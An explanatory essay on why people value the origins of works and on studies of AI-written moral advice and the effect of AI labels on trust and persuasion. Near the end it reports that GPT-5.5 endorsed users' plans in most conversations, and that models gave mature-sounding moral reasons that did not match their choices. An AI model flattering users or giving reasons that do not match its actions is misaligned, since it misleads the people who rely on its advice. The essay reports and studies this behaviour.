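Philosophers disagree about whether people should care about origins, but psychologists can study why they do. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments in which participants read about someone duplicating an original object. The object was sometimes a painting and sometimes an ordinary item, such as a piece of furniture, and the story of how the original and the duplicate came about also varied. Newman and Bloom tested two explanations for the higher value of originals. People might value the original as a unique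 creative act or for its physical contact with the artist, which psychologists call *contagion*.

The results supported both explanations. *The Psychologist* summarises them as showing that people value the originality of the performance as well as the finished object, and believe that the artist's touch gives a work something special. *Emmaus* has neither source of value as a Vermeer, because Vermeer didn't conceive it or touch it.

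Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes related research in which Newman and other colleagues asked 37 undergraduates about a student who makes an artwork or a tool. Someone makes an exact duplicate, and then the original is destroyed. The undergraduates were less inclined to see the duplicate as a continuation of the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool. They were more inclined to do so if the artist had made the duplicate himself. This fits the earlier results, although the sample was small.

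Participants in these experiments read about objects but didn't look at them, so the results show what people think they value, not whether an original would look better to them than a duplicate. The results also don't show that people are right to value originals. The belief that Vermeer's touch lingers in the paint sounds like magic, but *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical reply to Newman and Bloom, denies that such feelings clearly mislead people when they judge art.

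The same reply raises the question of whether people like originals for their history or simply because there is only one of each. An experimenter could test this by offering people a choice between one of a hundred prints an artist made by hand and the only copy of a picture a machine made from the artist's design. A preference for the print would suggest that history matters more to them than rarity.

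### Which kinds of speech are like paintings?

Physical contact with the maker matters much less for a text than for a painting. Goodman held that a work can be forged only if no notation settles which copies are genuine. A score settles this for a piece of music, and spelling does much the same for a poem, so a stranger who copies out a poem correctly has produced the real poem. But people also use words to do things, and what they have done can depend on who is speaking.

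A proof differs most from a painting, because a reader who can check it doesn't need to know who wrote it. But a teacher who sets a proof as homework wants to know whether the pupil can prove the theorem. If the pupil copied it from a friend, the proof is still correct but misrepresents what the pupil achieved, just as the speeded-up Liszt recording misrepresents what the pianist achieved.

Apologies depend much more on the author. Suppose Anna breaks a neighbour's window, and her brother leaves a note of apology in her name without telling her. The note is well written, but Anna hasn't apologised. If she had asked her brother to help with the wording and then sent the note herself, she would have apologised, though the neighbour might wonder how sorry she was. Similarly, a promise such as "I'll pay on Friday" binds Anna only if she says it or lets someone say it for her.

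The author of testimony about experience can affect both what it claims and how much reason there is to believe it. If a survivor says "I was in the lifeboat and nobody came for two days", the word "I" makes the claim about the survivor. The same sentence from someone who was never at sea makes a different, false claim. If the speaker was in the lifeboat but tends to exaggerate, the claim is the same, but the listener has less reason to believe it.

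### Apologies with an AI label

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested what happens when a sender seems to have had help from AI. American participants imagined organising a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. In the scenario, people at a community meeting criticise the plan, and John sends a text message that either apologises or blames the participant. Some participants saw a label saying that John had written parts of the message with AI.

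In the first study, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to send such a message, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the rating for a warm person by the sum of the two ratings. If someone gives a warm person 6 and a cold person 2, the result is 6/8, or 0.75. A result of 0.5 means the message gives no information about whether the sender is warm or cold.

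That was the average for the apology without a label, and it fell to 0.50 with the label. The message blaming the participant scored 0.39 without the label, which suggests a cold sender, and 0.50 with it. The label seemed to make both messages uninformative about John's character, but the change for the blaming message alone was small enough to be due to chance.

The second study added messages of thanks and boasting, and 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

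| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

Without AI labels on the messages, John seemed about 1.6 points warmer after thanking or apologising than after boasting or blaming. With labels, the gap was about 0.5 points. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label weakens a message's effect, good or bad, on how people see its sender.

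The evidence is much stronger for the good messages, thanks and apologies. Their lower ratings accounted for over four-fifths of the narrowing, while neither of the small rises for boasts and blame was statistically significant. With groups this size, the true change for blame could be anywhere from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.7. The results still count against the idea that people simply think badly of anyone who uses AI, because the label would then have lowered ratings for boasts and blame about as much as for thanks and apologies.

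Participants who saw the label also said why they thought John had used AI. Most often they thought he wanted help finding the right words, and only rarely that he didn't care, but they rated him as less competent. The researchers suggest that people treat the effort of finding one's own words as a sign of real feeling. But the study didn't include a label saying that a friend had helped John, so the results can't show whether participants were reacting to AI or to help of any kind.

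ChatGPT had written all the messages, including the unlabelled ones. Much like Bredius, participants who saw the unlabelled apology gave John credit for words he had supposedly written himself. John was imaginary, so nobody had to decide whether to forgive him, and people might pay less attention to a label on a message from a real friend.

### When is the origin part of what is being judged?

Whether a work's origin is part of its value depends on the work and on the question the judge is asking about it. If learning the true origin would change what is being claimed, the origin is part of what is being judged, and hiding it leaves the judge with a different question. If it would change only how far to trust the claim, the origin is evidence, and hiding it may or may not make the judgment more accurate, as with the two sources in the earlier model.

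| Question for the judge | If the true origin is not what the judge supposed | Role of the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof correct? | The proof is the same, but the judge may want to check it again | Evidence |
| Can this pupil prove the theorem? | The proof shows someone else's ability | Part of what is judged |
| Has Anna apologised? | A note she knew nothing about is not her apology | Part of what is judged |
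| How sorry is Anna, if she had help with the wording? | She has still apologised, but her words reveal less | Evidence |
| Did this speaker survive two days in a lifeboat? | "I" refers to somebody else | Part of what is judged |
| Do the colours in this painting work together? | The colours are the same | None, if the judge can see them well |
| What did this painter achieve? | The achievement is a different one | Part of what is judged |

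By this test, the AI label on John's apology mostly affected trust. Participants treated his words as weaker evidence of a warm character, though the researchers didn't ask them whether he had failed to apologise. Someone who believes that a proper apology requires finding one's own words would object that John had done only part of what he claimed to do.

The test doesn't settle the dispute between Lessing and Dutton, because they disagree about what a judge of paintings should assess. Lessing would ask about the colours and composition, and Dutton about the achievement as well. Competition organisers can choose either question, but they should tell the judges which one. The test is also harder to apply to ambiguous texts. If Asch was right about how readers understand the word "rebellion" in Jefferson's sentence, the author's name changes what they take the sentence to claim.

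Many moral arguments contain both kinds of material. Suppose a former prisoner writes that solitary confinement made her hear voices, that the state shouldn't damage people's minds as a punishment, and that the state should therefore end the practice. The first statement is testimony, and it would be a different claim if a prison reformer had made it up for her. As with the argument about the pork, her identity doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows. Once someone had checked that she had been in solitary confinement, an editor could remove her name and tell readers only that the writer had been held there.

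## How do AI moral answers fare when the source is hidden?

Readers who don't know the source usually rate an AI system's answers to moral questions at least as highly as the human answers they are compared with. The AI's lead is clearest over undergraduates and close to zero over a professional ethicist. These ratings measure which answers people prefer, but nobody has an answer key to check whether those answers are right.

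### GPT-4 against the best of 68 students

In 2000 Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its answers to moral questions from a person's. Because a machine could fail this test by giving better answers than people do, Allen and colleagues also proposed a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024).

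The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two trained raters picked the best student answer on each act, partly by how much they agreed with it. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same question and kept its first answer. They limited it to 600 characters because it would otherwise have written much more than the students. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases such as "in my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

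Of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks. They read the ten pairs of answers without labels and, for each pair, responded to ten questions by choosing one answer or "no preference". The table uses averages from the journal version of *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. A lead of 2 means that the average participant chose GPT-4's answer in two more pairs than the student's, for example six against four.

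| Which answer or author is... | GPT-4's average lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| The one you agree with more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| A better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, but their measure reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, and the size of its lead is moderate. The lead is largest on intelligence and rationality, where one would expect polished writing to help most. It is also larger for serious wrongs such as robbery than for breaches of convention such as the T-shirt.

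The blinding worked well at this stage. When asked who had written the answers, only seven participants suggested an AI, while 153 thought undergraduates had written them all. Prejudice for or against machines therefore cannot have affected the ratings much.

Participants then learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and had to say which. Across the ten pairs, 71 per cent of their guesses were right, ranging from 58 per cent on a case of arson to 82 per cent on a man trying on a shirt in a shop. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, reports that they were right in about 80 per cent of cases, but that figure is the share of participants who got more than half of their guesses right. If they had all guessed at random, about 38 per cent would have done so.

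When asked what differences they had noticed, 70 per cent of participants mentioned word choice and 70 per cent mentioned length. Aharoni suggested to Dolan that people recognised the AI because it was "too good". The participants' explanation is simpler and fits the material. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. GPT-4's also varied less in length, from 331 to 467 characters compared with 192 to 560 for the students', and someone reading ten pairs in a row might well notice that. But people often don't know what prompted a guess, and the researchers asked about the differences only after revealing that an AI was involved.

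### Was it only the style?

A response in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its writing style. The answers about the armed robbery make this plausible. Both answers condemn the robber. The student writes that he "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction", while GPT-4 refers to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Since the verdicts were the same, anyone who preferred GPT-4's answer must have preferred its reasons or its prose.

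The reasons differ a little. The student assumes that the victim was hard-working, which the scenario doesn't mention, and a careful reader might mark the answer down for that. But GPT-4's remark about "a cycle of addiction and harm" adds little to what the student said about addiction, and mostly sounds more educated.

Aharoni and colleagues acknowledged that style and content may be hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. They suggested matching the lengths of the responses more closely, or even collecting moral responses as pictures. A more direct test would swap the styles. GPT-4 would rewrite each student's reasons in its own style, students would rewrite GPT-4's reasons in theirs, and new raters would compare all four versions. If they rated the students' reasons in GPT-4's prose higher than GPT-4's reasons in the students' prose, style would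 matter more than content. Someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't added or dropped a reason.

Even if style explains the whole lead, a person who wants advice still gains something from an explanation they can follow. But finding out that GPT-4 writes better than a student is very little evidence that it reasons better.

### GPT-4 against "The Ethicist"

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) made a harder comparison, between GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and a professional writer. The writer was Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful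 and correct than Appiah's.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training text may have included some of the columns in that comparison. If so, the model could have borrowed Appiah's own reasoning, and the raters would partly have been comparing his answers with a paraphrase of them. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using twenty columns published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would imitate his style.

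For their first experiment, in autumn 2023, they recruited 100 people online, 69 Wharton MBA students and 18 experts (academics and clergy), 17 of whom took part. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, without knowing the source. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on average, with a 95 per cent range from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 higher, so neither had a clear lead. The rest saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published coefficients.

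| Panel | Chose GPT-4's advice | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| All three | 57% | 50–64% |

Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that the experts were "probably the gold standard". But only 11 of them made these choices, and the result is compatible with experts preferring Appiah two times out of three or GPT-4 three times out of four. The paper concludes that experts judge the two kinds of advice equally valuable, but the panel was too small to establish that.

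Some of the other participants may not have read very carefully. Meincke and colleagues discarded any response that came less than 20 seconds after the dilemma appeared, which removed 46 of the MBA students' 309 responses. A response from someone who spent 25 seconds on a dilemma and two replies would still have counted.

The second experiment had 642 online participants in three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4 per cent of the time. Another group read both pieces of advice with truthful labels and found the AI's more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. The last group read the same advice without labels and chose the AI's 53.7 per cent of the time.

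The labels alone therefore lowered the AI's result by about 7 percentage points. The larger rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is harder to interpret, because the first figure measures which source people would want and the second measures which advice was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also report that a programming error removed their planned attention checks.

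The unlabelled result is close to a draw, and GPT-4's performance varied widely between dilemmas. The published coefficients imply that it would win about 69 per cent of choices on a dilemma one standard deviation more favourable to it than average, and about 39 per cent on one that was one standard deviation less favourable. With twenty dilemmas, this variation alone gives the overall figure a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a different set of twenty could easily have put Appiah ahead.

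On four fairly unemotional dilemmas, such as whether one may move other people's unattended things on a beach, people who read GPT-4's labelled advice liked it less than the first group had liked the idea of asking an AI. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. This hints at what suits GPT-4 badly, but Meincke and colleagues noticed the pattern afterwards and did not test it.

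In the units of the earlier table, GPT-4's lead over Appiah was about 1.4 pairs in ten in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second, smaller than its lead of 2.1 over the students on agreement. Matching the style may have removed much of GPT-4's advantage, but the human opponent also changed from an undergraduate to a professional, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

One sample reply also doesn't guarantee that two texts are equally well written. Terwiesch told Scientific American that it is hard to separate the appeal of an AI's moral advice from its delivery. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training.

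### Harder cases and suspicious readers

An overall preference can hide different strengths, so Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked separately about five skills, including spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, and recognising what further information would help. The 590 raters compared unlabelled answers from six AI models and ordinary people to twelve published scenarios. Kilov and colleagues had chosen the best human answer to each scenario from those of 22 volunteers.

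No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five skills. GPT-4o had the biggest lead, on spotting relevant features, equivalent to winning about 58 per cent of its comparisons with a person. On average, 72 per cent of raters sided with the majority on each comparison. That is not far above the 61 per cent or so expected if the roughly one dozen raters who judged each pair had chosen at random.

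In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios in which the morally important facts lay among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. They conclude that standard scenarios make AI models look better than they are, because whoever wrote the scenario has already picked out the relevant facts. Letters to "The Ethicist" may have the same effect, since their writers have usually worked out what is troubling them and left out the rest. An adviser who had to question the person, or watch the situation unfold, would face a harder task.

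Hiding the label can also fail to conceal the source when readers know that an AI may be involved. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people read justifications for decisions in 60 scenarios, some written by people and some by two old models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Readers guessed the source of each justification and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were right 64 per cent of the time for one model's set and 71 per cent for the other's.

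In the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, readers agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones, though this was clear only for the newer model. In general, however, they agreed more with answers they believed a person had written. Their guesses about the source may have influenced their judgments, as with referees who guess a hidden author. It could also be that people who disliked an answer then decided a machine had written it. Aharoni's participants did not have to guess the source while they were rating, so their ratings are a better test of the text alone.

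### What a blind rating measures

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, objected in Scientific American to treating the average opinion of online raters as more reliable than Appiah's. He said a rater who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. This is a serious objection to any claim that the AI's advice was *better*, because advice that matches a culture's average opinion will do well with a panel drawn from that culture, whether or not the opinion is right. In a slave-owning society, for example, a blind panel might well have preferred a smooth defence of slavery to an abolitionist's argument.

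The objection has less force against the more modest conclusion that AI moral advice isn't obviously shallow or repellent. If it were, thousands of blind choices should have gone heavily against it, and they didn't. The Paris tasting supported a similarly modest conclusion about French wine.

People may also approve of advice because it agrees with them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, others with another participant, and the rest with nobody. They knew what kind of adviser they had, so this was not a blind test, but it shows that a high rating can mean little. Participants found GPT-5.5 far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet on average they gave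 the charity £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. Chance could explain these differences.

GPT-5.5 endorsed the participant's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47 per cent. Participants who felt that their adviser, human or AI, had agreed with them tended to find that adviser less manipulative. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average. A blind rating of a single written answer may therefore reveal little about what the same model would tell someone who had already stated a preference.

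Mature moral language is not good evidence of mature reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models, regardless of size, overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages on a scale of moral development. Some models chose actions that didn't match the reasons they gave. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training teaches models the rhetoric of moral maturity, though it acknowledges that its evidence for that cause is only correlational. Raters who read one explanation at a time couldn't notice such a mismatch.

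Instead of asking people which answer they like, researchers can check each answer against a list of points it ought to cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026) did this with newer models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, using lists that professional philosophers had written for a hundred dilemmas. An AI judge decided whether each point appeared. When the models simply answered the dilemmas, GPT-5.4 scored 68 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71. When the models did the philosophers' task and wrote their own lists, GPT-5.4 covered 88 per cent of what was on the philosophers' lists and Claude covered 89. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests had underrated the models.

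However, a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 86 per cent with its lists of considerations and only 53.5 per cent with its answers. If a small model can list nearly as many considerations as the best models, either listing them is easy or the AI judge is lenient. Either way, a high score for listing wouldn't show that a model can weigh the considerations well. The philosophers' lists are also moral judgments, but scoring against them should at least keep a well-written answer from earning credit for points it doesn't make.

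Researchers can check AI moral judgments for consistency without a list or a correct verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted AI models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. The blind raters could not have caught this, because they saw only one version of each dilemma.

Researchers could also test how much blind raters notice by planting mistakes, as the orthopaedic researchers did in their invented manuscript. They could put a factual error, or a conclusion that doesn't follow, into half of the AI's answers and half of the human ones. If raters marked down the faulty answers equally, whether the AI or a human wrote them, their preferences would deserve more trust. If they forgave mistakes in the more fluent answers, that would support the critics who attribute GPT-4's lead to style.

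## What changes when people are told the source is an AI?

People trust a moral adviser less when they believe it is an AI, but its advice seems to change their minds nearly as much as the same advice from a human. The measured effect of an AI label on how people rate an argument depends heavily on what the experimenter tells the comparison group about the argument's source.

Telling people that an argument came from an AI can affect their trust in the source, their rating of the argument, or their agreement with its conclusion, and it can affect one of these without affecting the others. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to visit his mother instead of going to a concert, because he promised her he would come. He may doubt that chatbots give good moral advice, admit that this argument is a good one, and still think he should go to the concert. An experimenter who asked only whether he trusted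 chatbots would learn little about what he thought of the argument or its conclusion.

### Trust in the adviser

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) tested trust in moral advisors in four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK gave their own opinion on a dilemma, such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding the people hiding with it. They then read a recommendation and a one-sentence justification. Some believed it came from a trained human expert, and others believed it came from an AI system built to give moral advice.

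Although the words were identical, people trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. The second experiment had the same results with 1,030 people and some gentler dilemmas, such as whether to give money to a malaria charity or help pay for a guide dog for a child at one's son's school.

People still trusted the AI less after Myers and Everett controlled for how much each participant agreed with the advice. But agreement mattered much more than the adviser's identity. The published statistics imply that agreement accounted for 17 to 28 per cent of the variation in trust that other factors left unexplained, and the adviser's identity for 1 to 5 per cent.

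Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect that they would agree again on a different problem. Those who agreed with an AI were less confident of this. Trust in an adviser is partly a forecast of how it will do on other problems, so trusting an AI less than a human, even after the same advice, is not necessarily prejudice. Irrelevant emotional details can shift AI models' moral judgments, so it is reasonable to be cautious about an AI's next answer even when this one is good.

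The label also changed what people inferred from a verdict. They were more surprised when an AI rejected the utilitarian option than when a human did. People trusted advisers less for recommending killing one person to save several, but human advisers lost more trust than AIs did. Perhaps such advice seems callous from a human, while people expect it from an AI.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) extends the main result to 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI advisers, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. But they tended to shift their own moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties instead of consequences.

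In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others refused to credit a robot adviser even when its advice matched their own thinking, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may not know what influenced them, so comments like these are better evidence that participants distrusted the adviser than that its advice had no effect on them.

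### Spotting a bad argument

An experimenter needs arguments with known faults to test whether a label changes how well people judge them. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used comments on news articles. In one, the commenter argued that people should stick to tradition because fear of snakes had saved many Nepalese lives.

Nahar and colleagues recruited 505 Americans and gave each of them 32 comments, half of which contained one of eight common fallacies. Each article came with a sound comment for some readers and a fallacious one for others. People had written all the comments with some help from an AI system, but the researchers randomly told readers one of four things about the source, or nothing. Readers rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5 and, at the end, how much they trusted the commenter.

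| What readers were told about the source | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| A human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| An AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| An AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| Nothing | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about 3.84 on average, with little difference between labels. Without a label, readers therefore rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. With an AI label the gap was about 1.3 points, so those readers judged almost as they would have blind. With a human label it was only about 0.5 points, so that label removed about two-thirds of the difference readers would otherwise have seen between good and bad reasoning.

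Participants were lenient about fallacies only when they thought the ideas were human. That included work labeled "human with AI assistance," which they took to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, but not work labeled "AI with human assistance," which they took to mean AI ideas that a human had refined.

Nahar and colleagues think readers relaxed when they believed a human had done the thinking. Readers who saw either of the two labels suggesting more human involvement finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who averaged 28 minutes. They were no less confident in their ratings, so they seem not to have noticed that they were judging less carefully.

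Asch's account of Jefferson's "rebellion" suggests another explanation. A reader who thinks a person wrote the comment about snakes may assume that the writer knows Nepal and has reasons for trusting the tradition. The reader would then be filling in a missing premise. Sound comments don't need this help, which would also explain why the human label helped only the fallacious ones. Asking readers to write down what each commenter was assuming would help show whether the readers were being charitable or careless.

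Readers who saw no label may also have assumed that an AI wrote the comments, which would make their ratings resemble those of readers who were told an AI wrote them. The only evidence against this comes from a different setting, the blind test of GPT-4 against philosophy students, in which hardly anyone suspected an AI.

The effect is surprisingly large. A human label raised the score of a fallacious comment by 0.95 points compared with no label, more than twice as much as a mainstream name raised economists' agreement on a scale of the same length. Expert annotators also disagree substantially about which comments in this collection are fallacious. Readers had received a short introduction to fallacies, and people who aren't looking for bad logic might show a smaller difference between labels. The finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on its size.

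Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three AI models, whose ratings hardly depended on the label. The gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 1.24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was wider than any of these among people who saw no label, and narrower among people who saw a human label. These gaps partly reflect how much of the scale each judge uses, so they don't prove that people who saw no label were more accurate than the models. But they suggest that an organiser who can remove the label may not need to replace human judges with AI ones.

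Readers might not welcome that solution. When participants ranked the kinds of label, they liked having no label least and the two most human labels best.

### Dislike of AI, or favour towards humans?

Meincke and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of ethical advice from GPT-4 and Appiah. Truthful labels lowered the share of readers who chose GPT-4's advice. Readers may have marked the AI down, marked the human up, or both. The average usefulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, help show which.

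| | Source hidden | Source shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's advice | 5.05 | 4.90 | −0.15 |
| Appiah's advice | 4.94 | 5.18 | +0.24 |

About three-fifths of the swing came from higher ratings for Appiah. Without the group that saw no labels, the whole difference would have looked like prejudice against AI. But readers rated both replies to each dilemma together, so thinking better of one may have made them think worse of the other.

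Appiah's label also gave readers more information than Nahar's did, because it presented him as an expert, which is some evidence that his advice is good. The word "human" on an anonymous comment is no evidence of the writer's competence, yet its effect on the rating of a fallacious comment was much larger than the effect of Appiah's label.

### Do people follow the advice?

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label changes how persuasive a message is. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. (The label was a plain statement of authorship, not a legally worded warning.)

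Moral advice can have a much larger effect. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him. ChatGPT had written all of it, but half of the participants believed it came from "a moral advisor". Only some of the advice included an argument.

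The table covers the 1,269 people who correctly recalled both the adviser and the advice. The last column shows how much difference the direction of the advice made.

| Stated source | Argument included? | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
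| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sources. But they tested the advice to push and the advice not to push separately, which makes a difference in overall influence harder to detect. Averaged across the rows, the advice made a difference of 58 points when it came from the moral adviser and 48.5 when it came from ChatGPT. The gap of 9.5 points has a standard error of about 4.7, so it is right at the usual threshold for significance.

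An earlier experiment by the same group supports the same conclusion. The direction of the advice made a difference of 55 points when the advice was attributed to a moral adviser and 38 points when it was attributed to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT label therefore probably reduced the advice's influence, but the advice still had a large effect on people who knew it came from ChatGPT.

People who followed the advice attributed less moral authority to ChatGPT than to the moral adviser, but they found ChatGPT's advice more plausible. When the advice included an argument, its plausibility averaged 4.31 out of 6 for ChatGPT and 3.79 for the adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people decided first and justified their decision afterwards. Someone who has followed an adviser with little authority needs another reason for doing so, and can say that the advice made sense.

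ChatGPT's higher plausibility ratings may have a simpler explanation, because the ratings leave out everyone who rejected the advice. If some people followed the moral adviser out of respect, while those who followed ChatGPT mostly did so because they liked what it said, ChatGPT's followers would rate its advice as more plausible even if they weren't rationalising.

### A philosopher, a chatbot and a laptop

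*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas rather than rare ones, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a buyer online who will pay $300.

GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side of six such dilemmas. In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read the advice for one side, which they believed came either from ChatGPT-4o or from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

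All three outcomes appear in this experiment. People rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), but rated the quality of the advice about equally. Their own judgments differed by roughly 13 to 15 points depending on which way the advice went, with no significant difference between advice from the philosopher and advice from ChatGPT.

The result for persuasion is weaker than it sounds because the estimated difference between the sources, about 2 points, had a standard error of about 5.5. The experiment could have missed a label effect of 10 points in either direction, even though 10 points is most of the advice's total effect.

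The second experiment gives better evidence that people can follow an adviser they have reason to distrust. Landes and colleagues had 490 people ask questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest useless ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project. Everyone then received sensible advice about a dilemma they had already answered.

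People who had seen the useless answers rated AdviceAI much lower, but the best estimate is that its advice influenced them at least as much. Even at the unfavourable end of the 95 per cent range, a bad record would have reduced its influence by only about a fifth. This comparison is more informative than the one with the philosopher because it rules out a large effect.

Across four studies in a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found no meaningful difference in persuasiveness between AI and human advisers. People often abandoned their first decision when the advice contradicted it, and were more likely to if they found the advice helpful.

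### Good reasons, bad reasons and none

If the adviser's reputation matters so little, people might be responding to the reasons in the advice. This would reassure anyone who worries, as Hills does, that people who defer to moral advice never come to understand why it is right. Landes and colleagues tested whether people were responding to the reasons in a third experiment with 663 people, in which AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option.

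One group read the original reasons, such as what the seller could do with the extra $100. A second group read only a recommendation, padded to the same length with a neutral description of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the online buyer.

The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. The original reasons were not significantly more persuasive than the bare recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI advice as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. Adding an argument also made no significant difference in Krügel's experiment.

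Good reasons may still have some effect. The published averages imply that the original reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation. By a rough calculation, the true advantage could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 7 points, and at 7 points the reasons would double the effect of the advice.

The "good" reasons were also weak. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the generous advice. The bare recommendation also came with a reminder that the online buyer would pay $100 more, which is the main reason for choosing him, so the longer argument mostly repeated what people already knew. An argument containing a fact or principle they hadn't considered would be a fairer test.

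The three groups of participants were about equally likely to say they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI recommended, even though its advice had moved two groups towards the selfish option and the third away from it. This is a reason to be sceptical when people say, as in the military study, that an AI's advice only agreed with what they already thought.

### Why the results differ

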